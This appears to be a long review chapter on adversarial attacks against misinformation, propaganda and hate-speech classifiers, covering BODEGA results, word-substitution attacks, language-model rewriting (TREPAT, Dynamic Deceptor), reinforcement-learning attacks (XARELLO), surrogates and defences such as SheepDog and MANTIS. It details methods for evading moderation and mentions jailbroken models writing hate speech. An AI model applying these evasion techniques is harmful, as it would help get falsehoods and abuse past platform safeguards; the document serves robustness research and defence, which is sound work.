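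In the BODEGA score for this example, confusion is 1 because the decision changed. Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six single-character edits, and the sentence has 131 characters, so character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or 0.95. If BLEURT rated the two versions at 0.85 for meaning (an invented value), the score would be:

1 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81

### The BODEGA benchmark

Before BODEGA, nearly every study of attacks on misinformation classifiers used its own data, classifier and attack, so the results were hard to compare. Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against four classifiers on four tasks: hyperpartisan news, propaganda, claim checking and rumours. They ran each combination once untargeted and once targeted, for a total of 256 experiments. Each task has 400 to 416 texts to attack.

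The classifiers are the BiLSTM with about a million parameters, a fine-tuned BERT, and two versions of Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The attacker has grey-box access, and BODEGA counts queries but doesn't limit them.

Besides the programs already described, the benchmark includes BAE, SememePSO and SCPN. BAE also uses BERT's suggestions but can insert words as well as replace them. SememePSO improves a group of altered texts step by step, much as genetic search does. SCPN paraphrases whole sentences without using scores. The table gives the share of decisions that each attack flipped in the untargeted test and the average number of queries per text, both averaged over the four classifiers.

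| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Claim checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 90%, 910 queries | 72%, 76 | 83%, 153 | 62%, 860 |
| Genetic search | 81%, 1,741 | 84%, 887 | 77%, 846 | 53%, 2,605 |
| PWWS | 79%, 2,052 | 74%, 132 | 69%, 226 | 46%, 1,107 |
| TextFooler | 77%, 793 | 72%, 62 | 70%, 110 | 46%, 654 |
| SememePSO | 40%, 309 | 68%, 100 | 65%, 145 | 26%, 330 |
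| BAE | 60%, 589 | 21%, 33 | 53%, 79 | 24%, 311 |
| DeepWordBug | 33%, 391 | 26%, 27 | 31%, 54 | 19%, 236 |
| SCPN | 82%, 12 | 54%, 12 | 66%, 12 | 41%, 11 |

SCPN needed few queries, but its output on news barely resembled the original articles. Its average character similarity there was 0.02, and its BODEGA score rounded to 0.00. BERT-ATTACK had the best score on three tasks: 0.56 on news, 0.57 on claim checking and 0.25 on rumours. Genetic search had the best score on propaganda, 0.49, but BERT-ATTACK reached 0.46 with less than a tenth of the queries.

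PWWS needs many queries on long articles because it tests every synonym of every word before it replaces anything. The number of queries therefore barely depends on how resistant the classifier is, and ranged only from 2,022 to 2,071 per news article across the four classifiers. The greedy programs that stop at the first success need fewer queries when the classifier is weak. BERT-ATTACK needed 488 queries per article against the BiLSTM and 1,561 against the larger Gemma. TextFooler needed slightly fewer queries than BERT-ATTACK on every task here, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Przybyła and colleagues used other implementations, and switched off BERT-ATTACK's handling of words that BERT splits into pieces because it was too slow on long texts.

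Rumour threads were the hardest to attack in the untargeted test. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that many posts in a thread give some hint of its credibility, so an attack has to alter several of them. BERT also models the language of tweets less well than ordinary prose.

The resistance largely disappears in the targeted test, where the attack started from rumours that the classifier had correctly flagged. BERT-ATTACK got 69% of these rumours past BERT, 93% past the smaller Gemma, 95% past the BiLSTM and all of them past the larger Gemma, which took 202 queries per thread. Only a third of the threads in the data are rumours, so most of the untargeted test probably consisted of making harmless threads look like rumours, which seems to be harder than the reverse.

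### Larger models and their weak points

The next table helps show whether a model that understands language better is harder to fool with synonyms. It gives the highest BODEGA score that any attack achieved against each classifier in the targeted test. A lower score means a more robust classifier.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
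| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claim checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The smallest model is the easiest to attack on every task. Among the others, BERT is the most robust on three of the four tasks, even though both Gemma models classify unaltered claims more accurately. On the fourth, hyperpartisan news, the larger Gemma is clearly the most robust. The often-quoted 27% is the difference on claim checking, where 0.52 is 27% more than 0.41.

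The 27% also depends heavily on one attack, BERT-ATTACK. On claim checking, it got 62% of refuted claims past BERT and 80% past the larger Gemma. Five of the eight attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and genetic search, scored lower against the larger Gemma than against BERT. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, fell from 27% to 3%. On rumours, however, six of the eight attacks scored higher against the larger Gemma, so the overall 27% doesn't come from BERT-ATTACK alone.

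A platform has to worry about the best attack available, so the results support Przybyła and colleagues' warning that a larger model is not automatically safer. But they don't show that size itself causes the weakness. To save computing power, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma, but not BERT, with a method that trains few parameters and stores numbers less precisely. Either difference could have affected robustness.

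### When a new word changes the correct label

Przybyła and colleagues checked by hand whether successful attacks had kept the meaning. They took the 20 examples with the highest BODEGA scores from each task, all made by BERT-ATTACK against the BiLSTM, and judged that 66 of the 80, or 82.5%, still deserved their original label. The changes in these 66 were of several kinds:

- In 23 cases the new text meant the same, for example with "houses" for "homes".
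- In 13 only a character or punctuation mark had changed.
- In 9 the grammar had suffered ("in their attempt to explained it away").
- In 6 the meaning had shifted a little.
- In 15 a larger change affected only a minor part of a long text.

These were the best-scoring examples from a strong attack on a weak classifier, so 82.5% is probably too high for successful attacks in general. Even here, 8 of the 20 rumour threads and 5 of the 20 claims changed too much in meaning. Failures on claims often involved names or numbers. In one, evidence from Wikipedia described *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 film, and the program changed the claim from "an American 1986 film" to "an American 1987 film". After this one-character change, the evidence refutes the claim. If the classifier had accepted the original, it was right to reject the new version, and the benchmark counted a correct answer as a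 successful attack.

None of the 20 propaganda sentences failed the check, but propaganda raises a harder problem, because replacing a word can remove the propaganda. Suppose the program had changed "the hysteria of the left" to "the worries of the left". If "hysteria" was the only word the annotators had marked as a propaganda technique, they would find nothing to mark in the new version, and a classifier that labelled it 0 ("no propaganda") would be right.

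The sentence might still qualify because it goes on to say that seeing the administration as anything but firm is "impossible", which an annotator could also object to. BODEGA can't account for either possibility, because it carries the old label over to the new text. A similarity score doesn't show whether the label still applies, since "worries" and "hysteria" are related words and the rest of the sentence is identical.

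The search makes such cases likely because it starts with the words that influence the score most, and in a good classifier those are often the words that break the rule. Replacing "clueless" with "ignorant" leaves an insult, but replacing it with "inexperienced" might leave only a mild criticism. If only the mild version gets through, the classifier has worked correctly, since the user had to tone down the message to get past it.

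Labelling by outlet creates the opposite problem. One successful attack changed "the entirety of east Aleppo" to "the entirety of south Aleppo" in a long article about the Syrian army. Przybyła and colleagues accepted the change because the rest of the article kept its slant. The label therefore stayed the same, even though the change introduced a factual error.

In earlier studies, volunteers judged whether altered texts kept their original labels. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 people, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated how much the altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small, although it is closer to the middle of the scale than to "very similar". Readers can still tell that a reviewer disliked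 a film after several clumsy substitutions.

Replacing words is more likely to change the correct answer in tasks that depend on exact facts. Li and colleagues asked people to judge whether the first sentence in a pair might support or contradict the second, a task similar to claim checking. The judges gave the correct answer for 90% of the original pairs and 70% of the altered ones. For film reviews, the figure fell only from 91% to 85%. Jin and colleagues illustrate how such errors arise with the sentence "a kid with red hat is running", which supports "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", although "girl" is a close neighbour of "kid".

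### Using explanations to choose the words

An attacker can also use an explanation of a classifier's decision to choose which words to replace. Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2023) tested this on hate-speech models in *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience*, using LIME, a common explanation method. LIME makes many variants of a text, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. Each word's coefficient in that model estimates how strongly the word pushes the classifier towards "hate speech".

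The researchers replaced highly weighted words with synonyms, using the toolkit *TextAttack* (2020). The toolkit separates an attack into a goal, a search method, a source of replacements and a set of constraints, so users can change one part and keep the rest. In a post about what men and women should do around the house, the program changed "always take the trash out" to "permanently take the rubbish out". The classifier's output went from 92% confidence that the post broke the rule to 51% confidence that it did not, although the gender stereotype was still there. "Permanently" is an odd choice, but any reader would understand it.

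Kumbam and colleagues compared an LSTM (a recurrent network), a convolutional network and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For each model, they calculated the share of its original accuracy that remained under attack. This share was largest for DistilBERT and smallest for the convolutional network. The researchers conclude that models whose decisions are easier to explain are also easier to attack.

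The ranking of the three models is plausible, but the conclusion about explanations is weak, because three models are few and they differ in much more than how easy they are to explain. The measure of explainability is also questionable. Kumbam and colleagues say a high value means that a few words drive the decision, but the measure is the share of words in a sentence whose LIME weight exceeds the standard deviation of all the weights.

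In the researchers' own example, the measure takes its maximum value of 1 even though they remark that none of the words contributes much. After the attack, LIME gave four words weights of 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05. The standard deviation of these weights is about 0.004, so all four words exceed it. The toolkit also restricted the attacks to sentences shorter than 100 characters, which excluded many of the posts.

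An attacker can use LIME to find the words that most affect the classifier's decision, much as TextFooler does with its deletion test. Both methods need only the classifier's outputs, so an attacker who can see its scores can produce explanations without the platform's help. Keeping explanations secret would not prevent this attack, though hiding the scores would make it harder.

### Newer attacks on the same kinds of classifier

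The LSTM, the convolutional network and BERT all date from 2018 or earlier, and the Gemma models in BODEGA are from 2024. Newer attacks have mostly raised success rates against classifiers of these types. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, combined LIME with beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions of a text at each step instead of only the best one. Besides replacing a word, their program can delete it or leave it unchanged. On BODEGA's tasks, it flipped over 99% of decisions by the BiLSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model that had been trained with adversarial examples to resist attacks.

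Genetic search has improved too. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% in their best case, compared with 27.6% for BAE. Their program changed almost twice as many words as BAE. It chooses words that fit the surrounding text but doesn't check that they keep the original meaning. To illustrate how the program stores its changes, they turn "green grapes are very tasty" into "green apples are highly tasty". A sentiment classifier should give both sentences the same label, but a fact-checker should treat them as different claims.

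Toxicity classifiers are also still vulnerable. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) found that their vulnerability varies substantially with the group of people a comment is about, so protection for some groups can be much weaker than the average attack success rate suggests. TextFooler is still in use. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) re-examines attacks in which TextFooler alters hate speech until a private copy of a detector no longer flags it.

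## Rewriting whole passages with a language model

TextFooler can turn "clueless" into "ignorant", but it leaves the rest of the post about the neighbour unchanged. A person who wanted to disguise the insult would more likely rewrite the whole post, perhaps as "The chap next door hasn't a clue, the muppet." In a rewriting attack, a language model does this for a sentence, a post or a whole article. It may change the order, length and style, as long as the text makes the same claim or delivers the same insult. Because a rewrite changes many things at once, it can flip a classifier's decision in fewer trials than a program that replaces one word at a time, but it is also more likely to change the meaning.

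### Classifiers that learned style instead of truth

Misinformation classifiers are especially vulnerable to rewriting because those that can't check facts learn to judge by style instead. If the fake articles in the training data use sensational language and the real ones read like newspaper reports, judging by style works until someone rewrites a false claim in sober prose.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how much detectors rely on such shortcuts. They arranged the data so that, for example, most false items in training had a negative tone and most true ones a positive tone, then reversed the pairing in the test. A detector built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was 31.0% accurate on a collection of Twitter rumours, compared with 89.7% after training on a random sample of the same size. They also had a language model rewrite texts in a more formal or informal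 tone, again with the pairing reversed for the test. BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 8.8%. Guessing would be far more accurate, so the detector was consistently classifying texts by their tone.

This is a worst case by design, since tone never matches truth so closely in ordinary training data. When Wan and colleagues reversed the writing style already present in the data, the DeBERTa detector did no worse on 8 of the 16 datasets and did better on three of those. The accuracy of two language models not trained for the task hardly changed, but it was only 54% and 59% to begin with.

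### TREPAT: many rewrites, few edits

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, built an attack called TREPAT that takes a language model's rewrites apart and uses only some of the pieces. A complete rewrite usually contains many more changes than it takes to flip a decision. TREPAT has four steps:

1. **Split the text.** The program cuts it at line breaks and sentence ends, and cuts long sentences at punctuation if the pieces keep at least 60 characters. Shorter pieces gave the language model too little context.
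2. **Rephrase each piece.** The language model is asked for five versions. It turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease".
3. **Break the rephrasings into edits.** A word-by-word comparison finds three here: "rise of" became "surge in", "is resulting in" became "has caused", and "discontent" became "unease". The program discards edits that only add or delete words, and very large ones.
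4. **Combine the edits.** The program submits versions with one edit each, keeps the five that lower the score most, adds another edit to those, and so on until the decision flips. If it runs out of edits, it has the model rephrase the best version so far.

Suppose a classifier gives the food-price sentence a score of 0.70 (all scores here are invented). On its own, "surge in" lowers the score to 0.66, "has caused" to 0.64 and "unease" to 0.55. If the last two together lower it to 0.49, the program stops and keeps the original "rise of". Three edits allow only seven combinations, but twenty allow more than a million, so the program can't try them all on a long text.

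The rewriting model doesn't have to be large. Of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the smallest did best on rumours and news in the preliminary tests. The most effective instruction was to move away from the text's original style, making news less formal and tweets more formal.

For the main test, Przybyła and colleagues used the BODEGA benchmark but allowed only 50 queries per text. The table shows the results against BERT, with the BODEGA score first and the share of flipped decisions in brackets. The simple form of TREPAT submits whole rephrasings and skips steps 3 and 4.

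| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.23 (35%) | 0.16 (56%) | 0.23 (39%) |
| Claim checking | 0.23 (31%) | 0.38 (64%) | 0.33 (44%) |
| Rumours | 0.03 (5%) | 0.10 (17%) | 0.12 (14%) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.00 (0%) | 0.26 (30%) | 0.17 (19%) |

BERT-ATTACK flipped about 90% of decisions on news when it had unlimited queries. Under the query limit here, it flips none, because it tests the importance of every word before replacing any, and the articles average 709 words. One of the two forms of TREPAT had the best score in 15 of the 16 combinations of four tasks and four classifiers, counting one tie. BERT-ATTACK scored best in the remaining one, propaganda against the larger Gemma.

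Some of that lead comes from not using queries to rank words. The researchers also ran a version of BERT-ATTACK that picks words at random. Against the smaller Gemma, it flipped 28% of decisions on news, more than the 23% for simple TREPAT, and its BODEGA score was nearly as high (0.19 versus 0.20). Against BERT it flipped only 11%, so the language model's contribution depends a good deal on the target. Both forms of TREPAT also use the classifier's exact score, which a platform's users normally don't see.

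The BODEGA score is a little unfair to rewriting, because character similarity penalises a faithful paraphrase for using different letters. Simple TREPAT's character similarity on propaganda was only 0.46, but its semantic similarity was also low, at 0.54, so these rewrites probably lost some of the meaning.

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful examples, each with one from TREPAT and one from the best rival attack, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT's example when they had a preference.

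| Task | Keeps the meaning better | Sounds more natural |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 64% | 53% |
| Claim checking | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 69% | 52% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 75% | 59% |

In one propaganda sentence, TREPAT changed "know nothing at all" to "don't have a clue", which keeps the dismissive tone. It tended to repeat words when rewriting claims. Where BERT-ATTACK had changed the film's year to 1987, TREPAT wrote "an american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but keeps the original year. The annotators only said which version was better, so we can't tell from their answers how many of TREPAT's examples still deserved their original label. The news and rumour figures come from only 44 and 41 pairs.

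### Fake news in the style of a newspaper

TREPAT searches for a rewrite that works on one particular text. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, used no search and no feedback from the detector. They simply had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

They tested 13 detectors on three datasets: PolitiFact (political news), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN, which mixes reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table gives F1, averaged over the real and fake classes, before and after the rewriting. The last row shows SheepDog, which they built to resist the attack.

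| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87 → 76 | 74 → 71 | 82 → 52 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted only | 70 → 42 | 56 → 40 | 80 → 60 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted only | 63 → 33 | 54 → 26 | 71 → 33 |
| SheepDog | 88 → 81 | 76 → 74 | 93 → 86 |

The detectors' scores fell by anywhere from under 3 points to 38. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on LUN lost the most. Wu and colleagues think this is because satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style, which is unusually easy for a detector to use as a shortcut.

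As with TextFooler, a publisher of fake news needs only the half of this attack that gets fake articles accepted. The F1 figures combine both halves, and later studies disagree about which half reduces the classifier's performance.

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same datasets, without training them for the task. Neutral and objective rewrites did little harm, but sensational and emotional ones cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value. However, GPT-3.5 produced all the rewrites, and its sensational articles may just sound alike.

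Overall accuracy can also hide how often a model accepts fake articles as real, which is the error an attacker wants. If a neutral tone makes a model accept more fake articles and more real ones, the two effects may cancel out in the accuracy figure. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) reports the errors separately. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly flagged 22 of 45 fake PolitiFact articles. After a neutral rewrite, it accepted 10 of those 22 as real. On GossipCop it accepted 128 of 267. Neutral rewrites worked far better against this model than positive or negative ones, which got 4 and 2 of the 22 PolitiFact articles accepted, respectively. An expert who compared ten of the neutral rewrites with their originals found no changed facts.

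The models in Singh and colleagues' study also stayed confident when they were wrong. On LUN, Llama 3 8B correctly classified 86.9% of the original articles but only 37.1% of the articles in the most damaging of four restyled sets, while its confidence under attack stayed near 95%. A platform that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers would send them few of these articles.

### Training on many styles

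SheepDog learns from each training article together with two rewrites of it, one in a sober tone and one in a sensational or emotional tone. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news is the usual penalty for giving the original article the wrong label. L_style measures how far the detector's probabilities for the two rewrites differ from those for the original. If the detector is 90% sure that an article is fake but only 40% sure about the sober rewrite, L_style is large, and training pushes the detector towards features that the versions share. L_attr trains the detector to predict why an article is fake, such as a lack of credible sources, with GPT-3.5's answers as the target.

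Nearly all the benefit comes from the rewrites. Under attack on LUN, SheepDog reached an F1 of 85.6. Removing the predicted reasons lowered this to 84.8, but removing the rewrites lowered it to 53.3, about the same as plain RoBERTa. Detection of unaltered articles did not get worse on any of the three datasets.

GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attacks, so SheepDog might have learned to handle only that model's writing. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using Google's Gemini-Pro as the attacker. The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake article as more suspicious than a random real one. SheepDog's average AUC on PolitiFact was 0.90 against GPT-3.5 and 0.89 against Gemini-Pro, so it resisted the new attacker almost equally well.

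AdStyle searches for rewriting instructions instead of using SheepDog's four fixed tones. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes 30 new instructions based on how much earlier ones confused the detector, and AdStyle uses three of them in training. One asked for "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror". Newspapers don't use that tone, but AdStyle still scored 0.94 against GPT-3.5 and 0.91 against Gemini-Pro.

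A detector that resists one kind of rewrite may not resist another. When Tahmasebi and colleagues made the GossipCop articles emotionally neutral, SheepDog's F1 fell to 39.6, mainly because it wrongly flagged 93% of the real articles. It still caught 96% of the fake ones. A fake-news publisher would therefore gain nothing from this rewrite, but a platform that used the detector would be removing real news.

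AdSent, by Tahmasebi and colleagues, uses a language model to neutralise every article before classifying it, both in training and in use. This raised F1 on the neutral GossipCop articles to about 78, but it requires running the language model on every incoming text. *MANTIS* (2026) avoids this by preparing six rewrites of each training article in advance, which vary in style, emotion and how strongly they encourage readers to share them. At each training step, the detector learns from the original and whichever rewrite it currently handles worst. Classifying a set of Chinese posts took 0.17 GPU-hours with MANTIS and 14 with AdSent.

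The next table shows how many of the correctly classified articles the classifier mislabelled after at least one of three rewrites. The rewrites made fake articles more sober and real ones more sensational.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted only | 46.2% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted only | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 15.7% |
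| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| MANTIS | 7.5% | 5.1% |

The PolitiFact test has only 90 articles, so the gap between AdSent and MANTIS amounts to about one article. The GossipCop test has 1,584 articles and is better evidence that MANTIS helps. DeepSeek's 9.6% on GossipCop is less impressive than it looks, because the model classified only 60% of the unaltered articles correctly. MANTIS was also trained on the kinds of rewrite used in this test. On Wu and colleagues' four restyled versions of PolitiFact, MANTIS beat SheepDog on all four but beat AdSent on only two.

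None of this training teaches a detector which claims are true. After training on English celebrity news, MANTIS classified only 61% of the unaltered Chinese posts correctly. Both the language and the topic had changed, so it's hard to say which mattered more, but a detector that recognised falsehoods should have done better.

### Several models working together

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, divided the rewriting among several language-model roles. In their Dynamic Deceptor, one model explains why the target flagged a text, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth rates how similar the result is to the original. If the target still flags the text or the rating is too low, the models revise it, up to eight times. The attacker sees only the target's decisions. Another version, Static Deceptor, needs less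 computation because it gives the rewriting model fixed instructions and leaves the analysis to that model.

All the texts in the test broke a rule, and the target had correctly flagged them. These are the Dynamic Deceptor's success rates when the same model served as attacker and target:

| Texts | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or offensive posts | 99% | 97% |
| Toxic comments | 86% | 75% |
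| False political statements | 100% | 65% |
| Spam text messages | 64% | 52% |

An older attack, in which a language model follows fixed instructions such as adding typos or synonyms, succeeded at most 1% of the time. The new attack cost about seven cents per text with GPT-4o. Between 68% and 100% of its successful rewrites also fooled other classifiers that had not been used in the attack.

Sultana and colleagues read through the rewrites and found problems that cast doubt on these success rates. Rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive, and whether they were offensive at all could depend on the context. Spam had lost its links and phone numbers. Some false statements had been given a fictional setting, yet the model that rated similarity still scored them as highly similar to the originals. The success rates count all of these as adversarial examples.

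### When the rewrite is milder than the original

A softened insult counts as an adversarial example only if it is still an insult. Here are four rewrites of the post about the neighbour:

| Rewrite | Is it still an insult? |
|---|---|
| The chap next door hasn't a clue, the muppet. | Yes |
| My neighbour proves you can own a hedge trimmer without owning a brain. | Yes, though it contains no insulting word |
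| My neighbour could do with some practice on the hedge trimmer. | No |
| My neighbour, the great expert, is out with the hedge trimmer again. | Probably, if readers notice the sarcasm |

If a classifier passes either of the first two, the attack has worked. If only the third gets through, moderation has worked, just as it would if the author had to replace "clueless" with "inexperienced". This is true even though the author is just as contemptuous as before and the neighbour may still feel mocked, because a rule against insults governs what people post, and almost any criticism would break it if contempt alone were enough.

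That reasoning depends on the rule being about wording. "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" is polite, but no softer phrasing would make it acceptable under a rule against discrimination. A made-up story is also just as false when it is rewritten in the style of CNN, so restyled fake news is a much clearer case of evasion than softened abuse. Propaganda falls between the two, as when "the hysteria of the left" becomes "the worries of the left".

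A spam message that loses its link or phone number in the rewrite is of little use to a spammer. Sultana and colleagues point out that a real attacker could put the link back, but the classifier might then flag the message because of it. The reported success rate applies to the version without the link.

A similarity rating doesn't show whether a rewritten post still breaks the platform's rule. A better test would have annotators label each rewrite under that rule without seeing the original. If 97% of hateful posts got past the classifier after rewriting and annotators still found hate in 60% of those (an invented figure), the real success rate would be about 58%.

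The softening probably comes more from the rewriting models than from the classifiers. Developers train chatbots to avoid abusive language, and Przybyła and colleagues also noticed that their models replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, most of which TREPAT then filtered out. Wan and colleagues' model sometimes refused to rewrite misinformation. A person, or a model without such training, might get an insult past the classifier at full force. Tests with softened rewrites therefore don't measure how well a platform's classifier would handle an attacker who doesn't soften the text.

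## Attackers who learn from the classifier's answers

Most of the attacks described so far start from scratch with every post. TextFooler, for example, tests each post word by word, even after attacking a thousand others on the same classifier. But spammers and professional propagandists face the same classifier every day, so they have good reason to save its answers and learn from them.

Suppose a classifier rejects "My neighbour is a clueless muppet" and accepts "My neighbour is an ignorant muppet". An attacker could learn from these two answers in any of these ways:

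| Way of learning | What the attacker does with the answers | What is left for the next post |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying lessons forward | Tries "ignorant" first whenever a post contains "clueless" | A record of which changes work on this classifier |
| Training a surrogate | Uses both posts and both answers to train a private copy of the classifier | The copy, which the attacker can test without limit |
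| Revising after a rejection | Rewords the rejected post and submits it again | Nothing, unless many posts share the instruction for rewording |

Hosseini and colleagues imagined a dictionary of misspellings for Perspective, in which attackers could record by hand what worked and reuse it in later attacks. Dynamic Deceptor revises a text after rejections, rewriting it up to eight times.

Surrogates and programs that reuse what they learned from earlier attacks need many queries in advance but very few per post, while revision needs several for every post. Published query counts usually cover only the post under attack, so they leave out the queries used in preparation.

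### XARELLO: learning which changes work

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, built XARELLO, which uses reinforcement learning to apply what it learns from earlier attacks to later ones. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and gradually learns which ones bring higher rewards. Each of XARELLO's actions replaces a single token, at any position in the text, with one of 20 tokens that BERT suggests for that position. The reward is 1 if the classifier's decision flips. Otherwise it is how far the score has moved towards flipping, so a change that lowers the neighbour post's score from 0.91 to 0.78 receives a reward of 0.13.

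Most texts need several changes, so the program also has to value a change for what it makes possible later. A neural network estimates this value, called Q, and training pushes the estimate towards:

Q(text, change) = reward + 0.5 × highest Q available after the change

Suppose one change gives a reward of 0.13 and leaves a text on which a single further change would flip the classifier's decision. The further change gives a reward of 1, which counts for half because it comes later, so the first change is worth 0.13 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.63. An alternative first change that gives 0.20 and no later reward is worth only 0.20. A greedy search would pick the alternative because its immediate reward is higher, while XARELLO learns to prefer the change worth 0.63.

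The network learns during an adaptation phase. The program goes through a set of practice texts 20 times, making five attempts at each text with up to five changes per attempt. It chooses changes at random at first, then relies more and more on its estimates. In the attack phase, the network stops learning and the program makes the change with the highest estimate.

The next table shows results against BERT on BODEGA's tasks, using only texts that BERT had correctly flagged. Each cell gives the share of texts that got through and the average number of queries per text. The middle column is XARELLO without the adaptation phase.

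| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO, no adaptation | XARELLO, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | 62%, 207 queries | 74%, 101 | 100%, 8 |
| Propaganda | 79%, 100 | 76%, 76 | 91%, 53 |
| Rumours | 69%, 366 | 77%, 423 | 88%, 223 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 95%, 754 | 31%, 796 | 47%, 691 |

On claims, learning makes a large practical difference, because a platform might well let a user post eight similar messages in a row but would hardly allow 207. On long news articles, XARELLO does much worse than BERT-ATTACK. An article of 512 tokens offers 512 × 20 = 10,240 possible changes, and five changes are rarely enough to change the classifier's decision. The program therefore seldom earns the full reward during adaptation and has little to learn from.

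The figure of eight queries per claim excludes the adaptation phase. For claim checking, this phase covered 3,200 texts 20 times, with 5 to 25 queries per text each time, for a total of 320,000 to 1.6 million queries. XARELLO saves about 200 queries per claim compared with BERT-ATTACK, so an attacker would have to disguise at least 1,600 claims to save as many queries as the adaptation used.

If the platform retrains its classifier before then, much of the effort may be wasted. XARELLO learns the weak points of one classifier, and retraining can remove some of them and create others. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the method's success in practice depends on how often platforms update their models, but they did not test it against an updated one. In their later paper on TREPAT, they add that repeated attacks on the same target might not be possible at all.

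*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), an attack in which two language-model agents revise a claim after each of the classifier's answers, avoids reinforcement learning because that method needs frequent rewards, each of which requires a query. Commercial services limit queries and charge for them. XARELLO also needs the classifier's scores to calculate its rewards.

XARELLO's reward does not depend on meaning, and its output reflects this. Przybyła and colleagues read 67 successful propaganda examples and found that the program relied heavily on altering pieces of words. "Colluded" became "copoluded" and "hypocritically" became "hypoclipically", which a hurried reader might not notice. The program also swapped emotive words for bland ones, as when "that type of injustice" became "that type of work". Like replacing "hysteria" with "worries", this may remove what made the sentence propaganda, so some of the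 successes in the table are probably not adversarial examples.

### Transfer and surrogates

An adversarial example transfers if it was found on one model and also fools another. Transfer is possible because classifiers trained for the same task tend to depend on the same words. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the 15 words that most influenced each of three hate-speech detectors. Seven words are on all three lists: four group names and the words "weak", "confused" and "lack". If replacing "weak" gets a post past one of these detectors, the same change has a fair chance of working on the others.

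An attacker can make an attack more likely to succeed by submitting a collection of texts to the target and fine-tuning a surrogate, such as BERT, to give the same answers. The attacker can then run the whole search on the surrogate and submit only the finished text to the target. The surrogate also allows white-box attacks.

In 2024, Przybyła and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples "are not transferable" and work only on the models they were discovered for. The results from HateBench show that this is not true in general.

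### HateBench: attacks with and without a surrogate

Shen and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could automate a hate campaign, from writing the posts to getting them past a detector. Part of this has already happened on the forum 4chan, where bots using a language model called GPT-4chan posted 15,000 messages on one board in a day, about 10% of the board's posts that day.

To build a test set, the researchers asked six language models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, to write about each of 34 groups, such as Buddhists, refugees and women. They used six prompts, of which three asked for something negative and the others asked for something positive or left the tone open. They ran every prompt three times unchanged and three times with each of two jailbreaks, which produced 11,016 texts.

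Two of the researchers labelled each text using the United Nations' definition of hate speech, and a third added a label when the first two disagreed. After they removed the refusals, 7,838 texts remained, of which 3,641 were hateful. Nine in ten of the hateful texts came from jailbroken models.

They tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and six open models based on BERT or RoBERTa. F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, with TweetHate, a model trained on tweets, scoring highest. All eight detectors did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. One reason is that detectors tend to mistake friendly swearing for harmful speech, and 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Even so, every detector scored higher on the machine-written text overall than on a collection of posts by people.

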